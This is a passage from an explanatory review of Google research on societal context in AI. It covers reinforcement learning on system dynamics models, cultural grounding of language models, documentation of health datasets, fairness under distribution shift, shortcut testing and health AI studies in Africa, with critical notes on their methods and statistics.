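Klu and Sethi also worked with Martin on using simulations directly in machine learning. *SDGym* (Klu, Sethi and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024) introduced software that turns a system dynamics model into a training environment for reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually learns which actions bring higher rewards. With a community's model, the agent could in principle practice on a more realistic society and search for policies that people had not tried.

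The only demonstration used an existing model of Norway's car market. The agent could adjust nine variables that indirectly affected how many people drove electric or gasoline cars. Its goal was to raise the electric share of all cars in use,

s = 100 × E / (E + P),

where E is the number of electric cars and P the number of gasoline cars. The reward at each step was the change in s. After 100 training runs, the agent did better than an untrained one, but not consistently. Klu and colleagues expected more training to help. They also described the agent's changing strategy as an advance on human modelers, who mostly adjust starting conditions, but did not compare it with a human or with the optimization methods that system dynamics already has.

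The paper's reported settings are inconsistent. A ten-year simulation with steps of 0.1 years has 100 steps, but the paper gives 1,000. The difference affects what the agent learns, because the training discounted future rewards by 1% per step. Over 100 steps, a gain at the end would count for 37% as much as the same gain at the start. Over 1,000 steps, it would count for about 0.004% as much. Without knowing which number is right, readers can't tell how much weight the learned policy gave to long-term rewards.

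Another limit is that SDGym's agent can change only constants, such as a tax rate. It cannot add a causal link or alter the rules that connect variables, because Klu and colleagues thought such changes would make learning unstable. In the Data for Black Lives model, collecting new data at screening created a new feedback loop, and the agent could not have found that policy. It also has no way to flag that the model leaves something out, as the participants did on their first call. It looks for the best policy within the model it is given, even if that model contains mistakes.

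### Cultural knowledge in language models

By 2025 Martin was working on a different way to bring societal context into AI. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025), which he co-authored, examined whether language models handle national cultures better when they can look things up. The team built a knowledge base of about 468,000 entries from four existing datasets, including Wikipedia summaries, names of dishes and landmarks, practices described on TikTok and Reddit, and known stereotypes. Software retrieved five entries for each question and added them to the prompt, in some versions after checking their relevance. The team tested small models from Google, OpenAI and the open OLMo project, all now out of date. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash could also use web search.

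| Test | Material | Effect of web search on Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge | About 34,000 questions on ten countries | More correct answers |
| Social norms | About 2,600 short stories | More correct answers |
| Avoiding stereotypes | About 4,600 questions | Many more stereotyped answers |
| Storytelling | 100 combinations of prompt and country, rated by 90 people | No significant difference |

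Search helped with facts because the web covers far more of them than any collection the team could assemble. When given four options for Ethiopia's most popular sports team, Gemini chose Real Madrid on its own. With search, it correctly chose "coffee", meaning the Ethiopian Coffee club. Gemini correctly answered 60.3% of questions about Ethiopia on its own, 62.9% with the best version of the knowledge base and 74.2% with search. The knowledge base lacked many relevant facts, and the software often retrieved entries about the right country but the wrong situation. About a fifth of the Wikipedia entries and a quarter of those from TikTok and Reddit concerned the United States.

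The correct response to every question in the stereotype test was to say that one is unsure. For example, a question might ask for the nationality of a person described only as "a fighter". A search for such a description can turn up pages that repeat the stereotype, and Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggested that the model then treats it as a fact. Gemini without any added material did best on this test. A developer who measured only factual knowledge would have missed this drawback of search.

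For the storytelling test, nine people from each country rated how culturally informed stories set there were, on a scale from 0 to 4. Each person rated 30 stories without knowing how the team had produced them. Neither search nor the knowledge base made a significant difference to the ratings (p = 0.827). The team concluded that knowing facts about a culture differs from fluency in it, the ability to write like someone who has lived there. The added material did make some stories more specific. For example, one story set in Mexico named dishes and games that the plain version didn't.

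The sample was large enough that the study would almost certainly have detected a fairly modest average effect. However, Gemini with search sometimes summarized the subject instead of telling a story, and raters marked those responses down. The lack of improvement may therefore be partly due to the model not following instructions, which a developer could fix without giving it a deeper understanding of a culture.

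## The Context in AI Research team's work on health data and models

SCOUTS concentrated on what happens before anyone builds a model, while CAIR studied every stage from data to human feedback. Many of the studies that Heller presented as the team's work had authors from other parts of Google or outside the company, so CAIR deserves only part of the credit for them.

### Documenting health data

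A Healthsheet is a questionnaire that the creators of a health dataset fill in so others can judge what the data are good for. *Healthsheet* (Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues, 2022) adapted it from an earlier questionnaire for datasets of any kind. All ten authors, including Heller, worked at Google Research. They interviewed 21 experts in medicine, law, machine learning and other fields, and tried out the questions on three public datasets.

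Some questions cover how the creators recruited people and whether someone with a disability could take part. Some people with multiple sclerosis (MS), a disease of the brain and spinal cord, have tremors or poor sight, so a study that runs on a phone app may leave them out. Other questions cover who recorded each person's race or sex, and which machines took the measurements. If a hospital scanned its healthy patients on one machine and its sick patients on another, a model could learn to tell the machines apart instead of recognizing the disease.

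A long set of questions covers labels, the answers that a model learns to predict. Creators must say whether a label is a firm diagnosis, such as a cancer confirmed by biopsy, or a proxy computed from other data. An honest answer for the healthcare algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues audited would have disclosed that spending was a proxy for need, but a developer would still have had to recognize why that mattered.

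All the experts said they would use Healthsheets that came with a dataset, but several doubted that dataset creators had enough reason to write them. The original questionnaire had 574 citations by then, but few of the researchers citing it had completed one. Completing a Healthsheet for someone else's data was also hard. Rostamzadeh and colleagues had to search websites, papers, code repositories and news articles, and even for MIMIC-III, a well-documented set of hospital records, they could not find out how the hospital collected some of the information. They acknowledged that patients could improve the questions.

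CAIR also joined STANDING Together, an international project to agree on standards for documenting health data. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out the project's 29 final recommendations. Heller and Rostamzadeh were among the paper's 50 authors. Eighteen of the recommendations are for people who create datasets. They should write a plain-language summary, name any groups that are missing, explain how they produced the labels and describe what part patients played. They should also flag labels that rely on proxies, such as healthcare costs.

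The other 11 are for people who build or test AI products with the data. These users should decide in advance which groups a product might harm, report how well it works for each of them, and then look for problems in groups they had not thought of.

More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, but a much smaller number decided the final content. In the online votes, an item would be dropped only if 75% of voters wanted to exclude it, and no item reached that threshold. Participation fell from 194 people in the first round to 71 in the third. A meeting of 26 people in June 2023 then removed three items and added one. The recommendations are voluntary unless a funder or regulator adopts them, and they mostly require disclosure, so a dataset can satisfy them and still be biased. A later paper, *Data Fit for Health Equity* (2025), relates them to learning health systems, which use data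 from routine care to improve that care.

### Equal scores, different models

Developers normally test a model on examples held back from training. A good score shows that the model works on data like its training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data the model is used on, for example because a clinic has older patients or a different camera.

A model that is fair in one setting can be unfair in another. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), again including Heller, studied a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on American cases and 12.86 on 1,843 cases from Colombia. Another model predicted which intensive care patients would stay longer than three days.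 It performed worse for people aged 45 to 64 than for other ages in general units but better in cardiac units, so a correction based on the general units could have widened the gap in the cardiac ones.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) described a further problem, which makes the effect of a shift hard to foresee. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that have about the same test score but work in different ways. Similarly, x = 2, y = 8 and x = 9, y = 1 both satisfy the equation x + y = 10, which gives no reason to prefer either. In machine learning, the random numbers that set a model's starting values can determine which solution the training process produces.

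To show this, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model repeatedly and changed only those random numbers. Fifty image classifiers had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, but on heavily pixelated versions it was 2.4 points. The shift alone can't explain this spread, because it should have reduced the accuracy of all fifty by about the same amount.

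The medical examples were smaller. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test (p = 0.007). Ten models for skin conditions seemed to vary more on one of the darker skin types (p = 0.03). D'Amour and colleagues called the skin result exploratory, and caution is justified because they tested four skin types. With random variation alone, the chance of at least one p-value that low in four independent tests would be 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11%.

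A hospital should test the exact model it plans to use, on its own equipment and patients. Good results from an earlier version do not guarantee good results from a new one, even if the developer trained both on the same data.

### A test for shortcut learning

A model takes a shortcut when it relies on something that accompanies a disease in the training data instead of on signs of the disease. Age is a difficult case because it affects the risk of many diseases, so a model may be right to use it. In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) therefore called the use of age a shortcut only if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance. Heller included this test among CAIR's results but did not co-write the paper. Of its six authors, only Jessica Schrouff appears in Heller's acknowledgements.

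The main experiment used chest X-rays and a model that detects effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. One part of the model, the feature extractor, turns an image into a list of numbers, and a second part uses the numbers to make the diagnosis. The test has four steps:

1. **Vary the reliance on age.** The researchers added a part that predicts age from the same numbers. During training, its errors also adjusted the feature extractor, multiplied by a chosen factor. A positive factor made the extractor keep more information about age, and a negative one made it discard that information. With 25 factors and five random starts for each, they had 125 models.
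2. **Measure what remains.** They froze each extractor, trained a simple new predictor of age on its numbers, and recorded the average error in years. A larger error means less information about age.
3. **Measure fairness.** They estimated how strongly age affected the model's chance of flagging patients with effusion, and its chance of wrongly flagging patients without it.
4. **Compare the two.** If models with less information about age are consistently fairer, the original training setup was producing a shortcut.

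The fairness measure, called separation, is

s = (|β₁| + |β₀|) / 2,

where β₁ and β₀ are the coefficients of age in two logistic regressions, one for patients with the condition and one for patients without it. A value of 0 means that performance neither rises nor falls steadily with age. Over Δa years, performance changes by a factor of roughly e^(sΔa), so s = 0.02 means a difference of about 22% per decade.

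The ordinary effusion model contained some information about age, although nobody had trained it to predict age. The simple predictor was off by 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 for always guessing the average age and 6.4 for a model built to predict age. Brown and colleagues then repeated the test on training sets from which they had removed some patients, either to widen the age difference between people with and without effusion or to eliminate it. The table gives the rank correlation between the error in predicting age and the unfairness, where a negative value suggests a shortcut.

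| Condition and training data | Difference in average age, with and without the condition | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, larger age difference | 11.2 years | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, ages balanced | close to 0 | 0.116 | 0.218 |
| Acne, skin photographs | 18.6 years | −0.177 | 0.075 |

The test gave the expected results when the researchers strengthened or removed the link with age. It also showed that how much a model encodes about age is not enough to predict how much its performance varies with age. Among models with age errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data and by 47% after training on the data with the larger age difference.

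The result was similar for race in models that detect an enlarged heart. Models that encoded more about whether a patient was Black or White were less fair. Some of the alternatives were fairer than the original with no loss of accuracy, so a developer could switch to one of them.

The acne result is less clear. Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut did not appear to be the main cause of the model's poor performance on older patients, which might instead come from acne looking different at different ages or from unreliable labels. But a weak shortcut is still possible, because the correlation of −0.177 is close to the −0.224 that counted as a shortcut for effusion, even though only the effusion correlation meets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The test can show that a shortcut exists, but it does not measure how much harm it does.

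### Predicting multiple sclerosis symptoms

CAIR's work on deployment included a system that recommends books to children with learning disabilities such as dyslexia. For health research, the team extended an open-source platform for running studies on phones and tried it out with a prototype app for people with multiple sclerosis. Such apps could fill a gap in care, because patients typically see a doctor only a couple of times a year and their symptoms change between visits.

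*Performance of machine learning models for predicting high-severity symptoms in multiple sclerosis* (Roy, Mincu and colleagues, 2025), a separate study with Duke University, used three years of data from an app called MS Mosaic. Heller was one of the eight authors. Users reported their symptoms every day and completed tests, while their devices recorded steps, sleep and heart rate. The models predicted whether any of five symptoms would be at least moderately severe in the next three months: fatigue, sensory disturbance, unstable walking, depression or anxiety, and cramps.

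The analysis covered 713 people, most of them with MS, who had used the app for at least three months. Shapiro (2025), in *Algorithm to analyze smartphone app data can predict MS symptoms*, reported that the best type of model had a "diagnostic accuracy" of 80% to 90% for each symptom. How good that is depends on how accuracy was measured. If a symptom were severe in 15% of periods, a model that never predicted a severe symptom would be right 85% of the time. The paper's supplementary materials include curves showing how well the models separate severe from milder cases, so the figure may refer to the area under those curves, for which guessing scores 50%.

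A person's history of the same symptom was the strongest predictor, and the models did worse without it, though still fairly well. A doctor could make part of the same forecast by asking how the past few months had gone, so the app's value depends on how much its other data add. Roy and colleagues built the models after the study had collected its data, so nobody yet knew whether the forecasts would improve care. People who kept using the app for three months may also differ from those who stopped.

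### Fairness in African health care

For the human feedback stage, CAIR worked with Sisonkebiotik, a community of people in Africa who combine machine learning and health care. Together they wrote a guide to starting and running grassroots research communities, as a complement to top-down global health programs. They also helped organize a workshop in Ghana in 2023.

A second partnership was with Ghana NLP, a Ghanaian language technology group. *Globalizing Fairness Attributes in Machine Learning* (Asiedu, Dieng and colleagues, 2023), which had one author from the group, considered which differences between people developers should examine when checking fairness in Africa. Fairness checks in the United States often compare racial groups, but most Africans identify by nationality or ethnicity, and African health surveys do not typically ask about race. The paper proposed adding colonial history,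 national income and country of origin to the usual list. Low national income, for example, can lead researchers to choose problems that suit foreign funders over local needs, a concern about problem formulation much like Martin's. The proposals came from existing literature, not a survey.

In the next study, *Nteasee*, Asiedu, Kauer and colleagues (2024) interviewed 50 experts in health, policy and AI and surveyed 672 members of the public in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa. About three quarters of those surveyed said they would probably trust a health intervention that used AI, and 98% expected some benefit for people in their country. But 47% were at least moderately concerned, and only 33% would still use a tool that was less accurate for one group of people. The experts talked more about mistrust, ethics and obstacles in health systems.

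Asiedu and colleagues concluded that the public accepts AI more readily than experts do and that policymakers should take this into account. Their sample makes the first claim doubtful. The survey was online, in English, and open only to people who had finished high school, said they read technical English very well and already knew something about AI. Nearly half were in their twenties. Respondents also answered mostly on fixed scales, while the experts spoke for up to two hours, so the experts had more opportunity to raise problems.

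Current and former Google employees wrote the study, and no one from Sisonkebiotik or Ghana NLP is listed as an author. Participants were therefore answering Google's questions, whereas in the Data for Black Lives calls a few participants replaced the organizers' question with their own.

By 2025 this line of work had turned toward language models. In April Google published work on testing language models for global health. In June the team presented *Nteasee* at a conference. Its survey included scenarios in which someone asks a chatbot about health, with versions that added the person's location, gender or religion.

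### Two kinds of causal diagram

CAIR and SCOUTS both drew diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, but for different purposes. To find out why the skin model became unfair in Colombia, Schrouff and colleagues drew a graph without loops. Age and sex (A) affect which condition a patient has (Y), and age, sex and condition all affect the image (X). They added a variable S for the setting, which is 0 for the United States and 1 for Colombia. An arrow from S to another variable means that the variable's distribution differs between the two countries even after accounting for its other causes.

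Such a graph shows when fairness is sure to carry over. If the model uses only the image, its error rates for each group stay the same as long as

P(X | Y, A, S = 0) = P(X | Y, A, S = 1).

Patients of the same age and sex with the same condition must produce the same range of images in both places. This guarantee still holds if the condition becomes more common.

Schrouff and colleagues checked each arrow from S by weighting the cases so that the other causes matched, then comparing the two settings. All three arrows were present. The Colombian patients were older, three of the 27 diagnostic categories differed in frequency after accounting for age and sex, and the images differed. There was therefore no guarantee, and fairness might or might not carry over to the new setting. The check requires diagnosed cases from the new setting, so a hospital would have to collect some before it could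 learn that fairness was at risk.

The loop diagrams that SCOUTS used give no such warning. The Data for Black Lives model can explain why a group with little trust in medicine supplies little data, but a hospital cannot use it to check whether an algorithm trained elsewhere will work for its own patients. CAIR's graphs can support that check, but they take Y as given. If Y had been healthcare spending, the check could have confirmed that a model forecast spending equally well in two hospitals, but the graph would have given researchers no reason to predict illness instead. A group discussing why some patients spend little might have thought of that.

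The teams also treated missing variables differently. Schrouff and colleagues left out variables that either dataset lacked, which kept their graph testable. Martin and colleagues wanted to include unmeasured factors, which made their diagrams more complete but harder to check. A developer could use a loop diagram to choose the outcome and the measurements to collect, then use a loop-free graph to test how well a model will work in a new setting. Brown and colleagues came close to recommending this when they suggested using participatory problem formulation, which Martin proposed in 2020, to better choose a fairness measure for their shortcut test.
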